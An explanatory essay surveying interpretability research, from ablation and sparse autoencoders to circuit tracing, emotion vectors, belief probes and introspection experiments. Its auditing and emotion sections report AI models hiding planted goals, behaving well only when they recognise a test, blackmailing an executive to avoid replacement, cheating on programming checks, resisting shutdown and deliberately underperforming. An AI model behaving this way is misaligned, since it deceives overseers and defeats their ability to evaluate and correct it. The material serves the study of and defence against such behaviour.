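Jonas and Kording forced single transistors on and checked whether a game started. Interpretability researchers can run much better experiments. They can choose prompts that need one particular ability, and they can swap in activations from another prompt instead of just disabling a component, as in the test with Juana and Kristi.

Language models complicate such experiments by compensating for damage. When researchers disable an attention head, later components partly make up for the loss, to a degree that varies between inputs. Hu and colleagues compare this self-repair to an experiment on zebra finches. A bird stops singing if researchers temporarily silence a certain brain region, but a bird with permanent damage to the same region soon recovers its song. The sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so it exaggerates the region's role. In a language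 model, a small effect from disabling a component may mean that the component is unimportant or that another one took over.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a tiny network to illustrate the problem. Two units, A and B, each copy the same input, which is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting just one unit to 0 never changes the output, because the other still copies the input. A researcher who ablates one unit at a time will therefore conclude that neither matters. One who looks for the smallest circuit that works will find two, A alone and B alone, and have no reason to prefer either.

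A different intervention shows that A does affect the output. If the input is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1, the output becomes 1. The same is true of B, and only an account that includes both units predicts all these results. This test was easy because the researcher knew where to intervene. In a large network, a backup route may operate only on certain prompts, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

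Interventions can also mislead when they work. In 2022 a method called ROME edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model even gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower, which suggested that the edit had replaced one stored fact with another. But Nanda told Wiblin that the edit had added a very strong signal for Rome that drowned out the original fact. If a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the edited model may also answer Rome. The first results fitted both explanations. The difference matters for deleting dangerous knowledge from a model, because suppressed knowledge is much easier to recover than deleted knowledge.

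### Sparse autoencoders and matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation gave six components for the chip, few enough to compare by hand with known signals. A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, which is more than people can label, so researchers usually have a language model label them.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether good labels are evidence of something a network has learned. The researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on several randomised versions of each. In some versions, the random weights had the same average and spread as the trained ones. As a control, they also gave the trained models meaningless input, assigning every word a new random vector each time it appeared.

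Heap and colleagues used a common scoring method on 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of what the feature responds to. It is then given passages with certain words marked, and judges from the description whether the marks are in the right places.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The randomised versions scored lower in the smallest models, and an earlier study had found a clear difference in single-layer networks. So the scores sometimes differ between trained and randomised networks, but a high score alone doesn't show that a feature reflects anything learned. Heap and colleagues suspect that random layers preserve structure that was already in the text. For example, a feature that responds only to the word "serendipitous"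 is easy to describe and doesn't require any training.

The trained and randomised networks did differ in a way the scores did not capture. In the randomised networks, most features responded to only one or a few words, even in later layers. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts. This evidence is indirect, since a feature can respond to many words without being abstract, but it suggests that the trained networks contain something the randomised ones lack.

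Features can also change when researchers retrain the autoencoder on the same network. According to Hu and colleagues, individual features may differ between training runs while the subspaces they occupy stay much the same. Claims about a subspace are therefore more likely to hold across runs than claims about a single feature. Because training rewards autoencoders for using few features at once, they can also produce strange categories. Nanda's example is a feature for words that start with E, except for "elephant".

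Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives a mixed verdict on sparse autoencoders. The company's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them and improved how accurately they reproduced a network's activations, but found it hard to tell how useful that accuracy was. Contrary to the team's expectations, probes built from a few autoencoder features mostly did not handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes. Autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal signal for whether the model can recall facts about a person or place. When researchers already knew what they wanted to study, the team found that building a dataset for it worked better.

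### Tracing a single answer

The chip study had no good method for following a computation from one step to the next. Granger causality analysis produced arrows between regions, but some were wrong and none showed what passed along them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) follows computations considerably better in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes the method.

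The researchers train a replacement model, which imitates part of the original using 30 million features, few of which are active at any time. For each prompt, they add correction terms wherever the two models differ and copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the answer. After removing weak contributions, they group features with related meanings and label the groups by hand. The resulting diagram is a hypothesis, which they test by changing the same features in the original model.

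One of their prompts is the Dallas question that Amodei cited. Besides the route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", the diagram shows the word "capital" activating features that prepare the model to name a capital. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

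The researchers then ran a similar prompt about Oakland, found its "California" features, and substituted them for the "Texas" features in the original prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", the wrong answer they had predicted, whereas a lesion on the chip showed only that a game no longer started. The result is strong evidence that the model works out the state before it names the capital. These two steps don't fully explain even this prompt, because the model also took a shortcut alongside them.

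In another case, the model wrote a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the next line. Replacing them at that point with a feature for "green" changed the probabilities of different final words, while doing the same at any other point had no effect. The researchers had expected the model to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the end. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

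Lindsey and colleagues estimate that tracing gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even the published diagrams capture only a small part of what the model does. The correction terms have no interpretation, and the method doesn't explain what produces the attention patterns. Some of the tests are also weaker than they look. When the researchers change a feature, they hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer match the diagram automatically. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

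The researchers also knew that Dallas is in Texas, and that a sensible procedure for answering the Dallas question would find the state first. This let them recognise the "Texas" features as an intermediate step, much as an engineer recognises a carry in an adder. Abilities that nobody knows how to break into steps will be harder to trace. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released a version of the method that works on models whose weights are public, so more people can now try.

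### Five questions for a claimed mechanism

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for judging how far evidence of this kind goes, plus a preliminary one about measurement. They draw on the history of neuroscience, where researchers moved from asking which neurons respond to faces to asking how whole populations of neurons represent, transform and use information. The Dallas trace answers some of their questions better than others:

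| What the principle asks | How the Dallas trace does |
|---|---|
| How much does the finding depend on how researchers measured it? | The diagram comes from a replacement model, but tests on the original confirm its main steps. |
| Is this the right kind of part to explain the behaviour? | The researchers assume that features are the basic units. |
| Does the network use the information? | Yes. Replacing "Texas" changes the answer. |
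| What does the part do, beyond having some effect? | Putting in "California" gives "Sacramento", as expected if these features stand for the state. |
| How do the parts depend on one another? | The main order is clear, but the attention patterns remain unexplained. |
| What stays the same under other conditions? | A prompt about Oakland gives a matching diagram, in the same model. |

Finding out how parts depend on one another often takes several different interventions. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement for a short time. Neurons in both halves of the brain were active during the wait. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the wait was over. Either half can therefore hold the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing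 only one half could not have shown this, just as ablating one unit at a time fails on the network with two copies of its input.

Answering the last question can also show that researchers chose the wrong kind of part. In some language models, the overall procedure for a task stays fairly constant during training and across model sizes, while the particular heads that carry it out change. A description of the procedure would therefore still hold when an explanation in terms of those heads would soon be out of date. Hu and colleagues intend researchers to revisit the questions as evidence comes in, and don't claim that answering all of them guarantees a unique explanation.

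### Looking for a planted goal

Audits with a planted fault, like the exercise Amodei described, can test whether access to internals helps people find something they don't already know. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the system that graded its answers, and to hide this goal. Three of four teams found the hidden goal. According to Wiblin, teams that used sparse autoencoders won. The fourth team could only converse with the model. It lacked both the internals and the training data that the other teams could search, so the contest doesn't show how much the internals contributed.

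Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a larger and better controlled comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target model and use one additional tool. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool. At the end of each attempt it could submit ten guesses, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right.

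With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools didn't involve internals. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts for an unusual way of questioning the suspect:

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the suspect continue passages of plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the suspect write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
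| A helper that supplies the opening words of the suspect's replies | 51.6% |
| Steering the suspect's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. Other internal tools helped with some models. Among models with the milder training against confession, five internal tools together raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference when they had learned it from example conversations. On models with stronger training against confession, the tools lowered the success rate by between three and four percentage points.

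Some effects were much larger than the averages suggest. One model was sceptical about regulating AI, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which highlighted features about AI governance. It succeeded in 14 attempts with a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, and in 15 with each of two helper tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and no internal tool helped to find that. But when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the clue it needed.

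Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator often failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the test cases. The autoencoder found relevant features for the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of one, as Jonas and Kording noted about the chip's adders.

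Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because the narrow training that plants them leaves readable traces in the activations. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was well behind the best models of late 2026. A more capable one might make better use of internal tools, though it might also ask better questions. Still, Barez and colleagues report a similar result from another group, in which tools such as the one that describes activations in words gave auditing agents no clear advantage.

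Questioning a model works best when the fault appears in its written reasoning. In an audit of models with planted medical biases, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that investigators without internal access identified racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. How often they identified a bias correlated at 0.79 with how often it appeared in the model's written reasoning. Internal access should therefore be most valuable for faults that never appear in what a model writes. In a 2025 contest that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, outside questioning was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

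The clearest practical success comes from a model in which developers had not planted a problem for researchers to find. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell to 0%. Google DeepMind recounts that the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with awareness of being tested. After they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. More questioning of the same kind would not have revealed this. But subtracting a direction can have side effects, so the loss of awareness may not have been the only cause of the misbehaviour.

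### Useful tools or complete understanding

The researchers who made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave did not know how it recognised a test. Google DeepMind takes the case as evidence that partial understanding can be enough. In late 2025 its interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now practises what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It chooses problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measures progress on tasks with a clear result, such as finding a planted goal. It tries the simplest method first, even if that method doesn't use the model's internals.

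Nanda had explained some of the reasons to Wiblin that summer. He said models are too complicated and messy for anyone to guarantee that one isn't deceptive, because the deception could be in the part that nobody understands. He once thought interpretability had a small chance of being enormously important, but had come to think it had a high chance of being moderately important. The team's announcement adds that self-repair makes the results of interventions harder to interpret, and that sparse autoencoders still reproduce activations with large errors that show no sign of going away. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk about the change, Nanda argued for work that researchers can check on today's models.

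Simple methods are sometimes enough. Another group had reported that models resisted being shut down while solving mathematics problems, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation. Nanda's colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan found another explanation without needing to examine activations, by reading the models' written reasoning. It expressed concern about leaving the problems unfinished, and the resistance disappeared once the models were told that allowing the shutdown was more important. But written reasoning isn't always faithful to what a model is doing, so this approach won't work every time.

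Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, gives a personal defence of the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing messages, where each experiment yields a small and possibly misleading clue. Someone who can see the program's inner state often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that future systems will differ from current ones, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

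In comments on the essay, critics replied that full understanding is unattainable, partly because, as Lillicrap and Kording had argued, a model absorbs so much of the world's detail. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. One critic asked why the aim should be called ambitious if it is only to give better answers than simpler methods do. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised, but thinks this leaves plenty of room to measure progress.

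The pragmatic programme has also been criticised. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply to Google DeepMind, argues that if work on internals has to beat methods that ignore them, the work that survives will be whatever improves the score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The audits support part of this worry. The helper tools in *AuditBench* found more hidden behaviours than the internal ones did, but they didn't explain how any of the models produced those behaviours. The objection is serious for someone who wants to know how a model thinks, but much less so for someone who must soon decide whether to release it.

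Barez and colleagues recommend neither programme for every purpose. They note that the AI safety community has not agreed on whether safety will always require mechanistic understanding, but they expect such understanding to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss. They worry most about false confidence. Suppose researchers examine 30% of a model's computation and find no circuit for deception. The other 70% could contain one, so they should report what they searched and not conclude that no such circuit exists. Barez and colleagues would treat even a well-tested mechanism as only the best explanation so far, and they use the shuffle networks to illustrate why.

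Some researchers who want complete understanding have started to change the networks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so each unit has only a few connections. This makes a model a little more like a chip, whose designers kept its parts separate. In 2022, researchers needed a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour in an ordinary model. Gao says that in the sparse models, half a dozen channels and units can explain behaviours of similar complexity. But these circuits explain models built to be understood, and sparser models are less capable than denser ones of the same size.

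OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the approach a very ambitious bet, with a long way to go before it could explain the company's most powerful models. A part of a model that has one role in one task may have others elsewhere, so a follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, tests whether researchers can understand single weights across all the text a model was trained on. Gao's nearer goal is an interpretable version of GPT-1, which dates from 2018.

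## Psychological questions put to model internals

Even if GPT-1 were fully interpretable, whether it believes what it writes would remain an open question. Belief, emotion and introspection are psychological constructs, which means that a theory connects each of them to many kinds of observation. Psychologists can't observe fear directly, so they infer it from what people report, how fast their hearts beat and whether they run away. A theory of fear explains why these signs occur together. Researchers can observe a language model's activations and weights, but they need an argument to connect those observations to a claim about fear.

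### Four steps from a pattern to a construct

Suppose someone claims that a model was afraid when a user described taking an overdose. The argument for this claim has four steps:

1. Researchers can read from the activations that the situation is frightening.
2. Changing that pattern of activations changes what the model does.
3. The pattern has a specific role. For example, it might grow stronger as a threat gets worse, make the model choose more cautious actions, and leave its arithmetic alone.
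4. That role is the one a theory assigns to fear.

For a claimed mechanism, Hu and colleagues ask about the first three separately. They want researchers to establish a part's role by stating what operation it performs and predicting where and when changing it should have an effect, and what should stay the same. If the prediction fails, the researchers were wrong about the role.

The fourth step is a judgment about what fear is, not a measurement of the model. Two researchers could agree about every recording and every experiment and still disagree about whether the model was afraid. One thinks fear is any state that detects threats and prepares a creature to avoid them, and concludes that it was. The other thinks fear is the perception of one's own pounding heart and tense muscles, and concludes that it wasn't. Another experiment on the model wouldn't help. They would learn more from studying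 people, such as whether patients who have lost most sensation from their bodies still feel afraid. Even then they might disagree about whether a machine can realize the same state as an animal, which is the old question of multiple realizability.

### Desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did much of the first three steps with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their own company, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories about characters who each felt one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed directions that also varied a lot in neutral text, which left one vector for each emotion, such as "calm" or "desperate".

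The vectors respond to what a situation means. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for more. The "terrified" vector is more active in the later layers when the dose is 8,000 milligrams than when it is 1,000, though the prompts differ by a single digit. A separate study, *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, took a similar precaution by keeping emotion words out of its input texts, so that differences in activations wouldn't just reflect the words in the prompt.

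The vectors also differ most along a direction that correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, a pattern psychologists would recognise. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this as a sanity check rather than a discovery, because a simple analysis of the emotion words might give the same result.

The researchers steered the model with the vectors during two tests that give it an incentive to misbehave, to find out whether the vectors affect behaviour. In one, the model plays a company's AI assistant. It learns from emails that another system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. In the other, it has to write a program that adds up a list of numbers, but one of the checks on the program requires an unrealistic speed. The model can pass by using a formula that works only for evenly spaced numbers, which the checks happen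 to use.

| Steering | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the programming task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model, because the finished version was too good at recognising the scenario as a test.

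Unpleasant feeling in general can't explain these large effects, because steering towards "sad" made blackmail rarer, as did steering towards "happy". Strong steering towards "angry" also made it rarer, apparently because the model told the whole company about the affair and so had nothing left to threaten with. Since steering can push a model into states it would never reach by itself, the researchers also ran six versions of the scenario 50 times each without steering. The "desperate" vector tended to be more active on the versions that led to more blackmail. Six versions are not many, but this result is consistent with the steering results.

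When steering towards desperation made the model cheat on the programming task, its written reasoning showed no clear sign of emotion, so someone who read only the text would have had no reason to suspect anything like desperation.

The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state in the assistant and did not find one. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a fictional character. To look for a lasting state, the researchers trained a classifier on dialogues in which characters showed, hid or had no occasion to mention how they felt. Choosing among 15 emotions, it was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But it responded only weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages it responded to most had little emotional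 content. The researchers suspect it had learned quirks of its training dialogues.

A model may not need a lasting state, because its attention mechanism can retrieve information from earlier text. In two versions of another prompt, a user says that a ten-year marriage has been going well or badly, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, the activation of the "happy" vector differs between the versions throughout the description of the party, and the difference is still clear just before the model replies. So the earlier news still has an effect, even if no single pattern stays active throughout.

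Whether all this amounts to emotion depends on the theory:

| What a theory takes an emotion to be | What the findings imply on that theory |
|---|---|
| A perception of changes in one's own body, as William James argued | The model has no emotions, whatever steering does to it |
| An evaluation of a situation that changes what one is disposed to do | The model has something like emotions, unless the theory also requires a state that lasts |
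| The use of learned emotion concepts to make sense of bodily sensations, as in the theory of constructed emotion | The model has the concepts but not the sensations |
| A conscious feeling | Nothing, because the study does not address experience |

The findings undercut the idea that emotional language in Sonnet 4.5 is only a style, unconnected to how the model acts. They do not count for or against any of these theories as an account of human emotion. A follower of James would have predicted that a system trained on human writing might represent desperation and act on it, and would still deny that it was desperate.

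It is also unclear whose emotion it would be. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character. A novelist can be calm while using the concept of desperation to work out what a desperate character will do next. The steering results fit this comparison well, but unlike a fictional character's decisions, the assistant's have real consequences when the model can send emails or run programs. The researchers use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of humans and driven by representations of emotion concepts. They ask readers not to infer that the model feels anything.

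The fourth step doesn't matter for some purposes. The researchers suggest monitoring the "desperate" vector while a model is working and checking its output more carefully when the vector is very active. This monitoring would work equally well if James was right. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a neuroscience laboratory's comment on the study, describes the proposal as a kind of psychiatric monitoring.

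### Truth, belief and lying

Belief looks easier to study than emotion, because researchers can check which statements are true. By 2023 two groups had reported reading truth from a language model's activations. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences labelled true or false. Collin Burns and colleagues used no labels and looked for a direction in the activations along which the scores of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as probabilities should.

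Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann criticised both methods that year in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Probes trained on ordinary statements failed to generalise to similar statements containing "not", which suggests the probes had learned something other than truth. The method without labels has an identifiability problem, meaning that several explanations fit the evidence equally well. If most people believe a statement, they usually don't believe its negation, so a direction for "most people believe this" could pass the same test as a direction for "this is true". Levinstein and Herrmann left open whether language models have beliefs. They thought tracking the truth might well help a model predict text, and that whether a model does so is an empirical question.

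Later probes worked better on negated statements. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues found that models represent truth along two directions, one of which reverses when a statement contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two directions, but a probe trained on negated statements as well can separate them.

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a deception probe on Llama 3.3 70B in situations such as concealing insider trading. When they set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary replies, it flagged between 95% and 99% of deceptive ones. But the researchers judged that such probes were not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

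These are impressive results for a detector, but calling it a lie detector assumes that the model says things it believes to be false in order to mislead. To label a reply as a lie, a researcher needs to know what the model believes, which the probe was supposed to reveal. A model that follows an instruction to play a dishonest trader may, like an actor, have no intention to mislead. Later in 2025, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argued that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which they would need to evaluate a deception detector properly.

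Another approach is to say what a belief has to be like and then look for it. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). An internal state is a good candidate for a belief to the degree that it meets them:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about things the model is in a position to know.
- Coherence: its values fit together, so that confidence in a statement falls as confidence in its negation rises.
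- Uniformity: the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the state guides what the model does.

A probe can provide evidence about the first three conditions, and steering or ablation about the last, so researchers can replace a vague question with several experiments. But the conditions are based on the philosophical view that beliefs represent the world and guide action. Someone who thinks that beliefs also require perception, or a commitment to giving reasons, would add a condition and might reach a different verdict from the same experiments. The conditions can also be met to different degrees, and the experiments don't determine how much coherence is enough. We generally accept that people have beliefs even though they are often incoherent.

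Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested whether models can report on their own beliefs. They gave each model prompts that contradicted something it had learned, such as evidence that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers used its activations to measure how strongly it favoured each answer, and sorted the results into three groups. They then showed the model 30 labelled examples and had it predict the group for new ones. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time on one measure and 54% on the other, which they took as a sign of introspection.

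In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether the task required introspection. They trained a simple probe on only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the rest of the prompt, and it was right 50% and 55% of the time. They suspect that the probe detects how common the names are, because models know more about things that appear often in their training data. The experiment shows that the model could have made its predictions from the names alone, as an outsider could, but not whether the model has conflicting beliefs.

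David Chalmers sets out a broader programme in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He observes that much interpretability research finds concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A belief, by contrast, is an attitude to a proposition, which can be true or false. One can believe that the bridge is open, want it to be open or merely suppose that it is, and finding active features for "bridge" and "open" doesn't distinguish these attitudes. Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of the propositions an AI system believes, wants to be true or considers probable.

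Existing methods provide only fragments of such a record. A probe can track one proposition that a researcher chose beforehand, sparse autoencoders find concepts without showing how they combine, and a model's written reasoning consists of complete propositions but may not accurately report how the model reached its answer. Chalmers also states that turning activations into a log requires a psychosemantics, an account of what makes an internal state a belief with one content and not another. Philosophers have proposed several such accounts but have not agreed on one. The programme can proceed without agreement, but two accounts could produce different logs from the same activations.

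### Noticing an inserted thought

A language model asked what it is thinking will usually give a fluent answer. That answer is poor evidence by itself, because the model learned from many human descriptions of inner life and could produce another one whatever was happening inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published in 2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested such answers by putting a known concept into a model's activations and then asking the model about it. The main thing internal access adds to questioning is a known right answer to compare with the model's reply, since the experimenter put the concept there.

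To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations when it was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for many other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added the vector to the activations at one layer while the model processed the question and replied. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identified the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" for no apparent reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong.

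At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and it never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. Injecting the same vectors did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Lindsey stresses that the model usually failed, and that much of what it added about its experience may be made up.

Other researchers have repeated the test on models whose weights are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts and two very large models. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) used models that process images as well as text. These are some of the results:

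| Model | Reported an injection | Identified the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | About 20% did both | About 20% did both | 0 in 100 |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 in 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 in 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (*Did I See It or Think It?*) | 61% | 3.3% | None |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because those for the two very large models exclude incoherent replies and each comes from whichever layer gave the highest rate. Even so, models detect injections much more often than they can identify them.

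One possible explanation is that an injection makes a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this by asking small models questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, and found that injections did make them say "yes" more often in general. The paper adds that larger models may not have this problem. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this bias with simple factual questions, but more with questions that resembled the original test. At one setting, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, but it reported injected thoughts more often than that, so the bias explains only part of the effect.

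*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoids the difficulty by having the model pick which of ten positions in the text received the injection, rather than answer yes or no. Three fairly small models all beat the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. When the researchers wrote the concept's name at that position instead of injecting it, the models rarely picked it, so an odd word in the text was not enough to produce the effect.

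When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. If it had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should have been related to the injected concept, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is. They attribute correct answers to the ordinary effect of steering, which makes a model more likely to mention the injected concept. In another experiment, making the model say the concept's name before the question improved identification more than detection, as one would expect if the two depend on different mechanisms.

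*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected vector. A set of features in the later layers, which the paper calls gates, normally promotes the answer "no". An injected vector activates many features in earlier layers, each sensitive to certain kinds of disturbance, and together these suppress the gates. When the researchers restored the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed gates into runs without an injection, the model falsely reported one up to 25% of the time. Identifying the injected concept depended mostly on other, later parts of the network.

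This circuit also explains why questioning a model can underestimate its abilities. After the researchers removed a direction involved in refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may teach models to deny having thoughts, and this denial may hide their ability to detect injections. Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in Qwen and Llama. Even when the models said they detected nothing, activity in the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as much as in runs without an injection.

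Researchers have read the signal, changed it and begun to describe its role, but it is much less clear whether that role is introspection. Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's test "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd" are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials that were odd in another way. In these, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, and the researchers did not alter its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported injected thoughts on these trials. When the researchers offered "someone manipulated the text" as a third answer, the models still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart. Gemma 3 27B, the model with the gates, also failed this version.

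The critique is strong for the models Singh and colleagues tested, but they had no access to Claude's internals. Lindsey had already run a related test on several Claude models, injecting a concept while each model read an unrelated sentence. When the injection was moderately strong, Opus 4.1 could often name the concept when asked what it was thinking about, and could also copy out the sentence word for word, so it had not simply mistaken the injection for text. This is still easier than working out where an odd internal state came from.

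Singh and colleagues would not call even a perfect detector introspective in the strong sense. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on its internal state, but the program would not be introspective in that sense. Some philosophers hold that introspection requires a second-order state, which represents another of the system's own states as such. Lindsey also makes this a criterion, and acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence for it. Other philosophers' accounts demand less of a model. Some say people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others, and some say people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true.

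Lederman and Mahowald note that their results resemble an influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people confabulate explanations of their own behaviour. On their reading, the models really do detect that something is unusual, but make up what it is. The many guesses of "apple" therefore support the comparison with humans if human introspection also works this way, but count against it if the inner-sense view is correct.

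### The case for behavioural study

Some researchers think the field has overestimated what internals can add. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that experiments with prompts are a behavioural science in their own right. They distinguish this from prompt engineering, the search for wording that works, without trying to explain why. An experimenter who varies one aspect of a prompt and makes a prediction that could fail is doing ordinary science. Researchers used this approach to show that an early version of GPT-4 could decode messages in a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, but had trouble encoding them. This surprising result required no access to activations.

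Holtzman and Tan suggest that people who met intelligent aliens would learn things by playing simple card games with them that would be hard to learn by dissection. They add that prompting has revealed abilities nobody knew to look for, such as the improvement in mathematics when a model reasons step by step, whereas interpretability has largely confirmed hypotheses that researchers already had. In their view, the neuroscientists' methods failed in the microprocessor experiment because they did not exploit the regular ways to manipulate a chip, and language is one such way to manipulate a language model.

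Jonas and Kording would probably agree with part of this, since they thought they would have learned far more from lesions if they had controlled the program the chip was running. A well-designed prompt gives an experimenter that kind of control. The audits of models with planted behaviours also support Holtzman and Tan, because the most successful tools were new ways of questioning the model. Internal experiments also rely on behaviour for their results. Sofroniew and colleagues established that the "desperate" vector matters by counting how often the model blackmailed someone.

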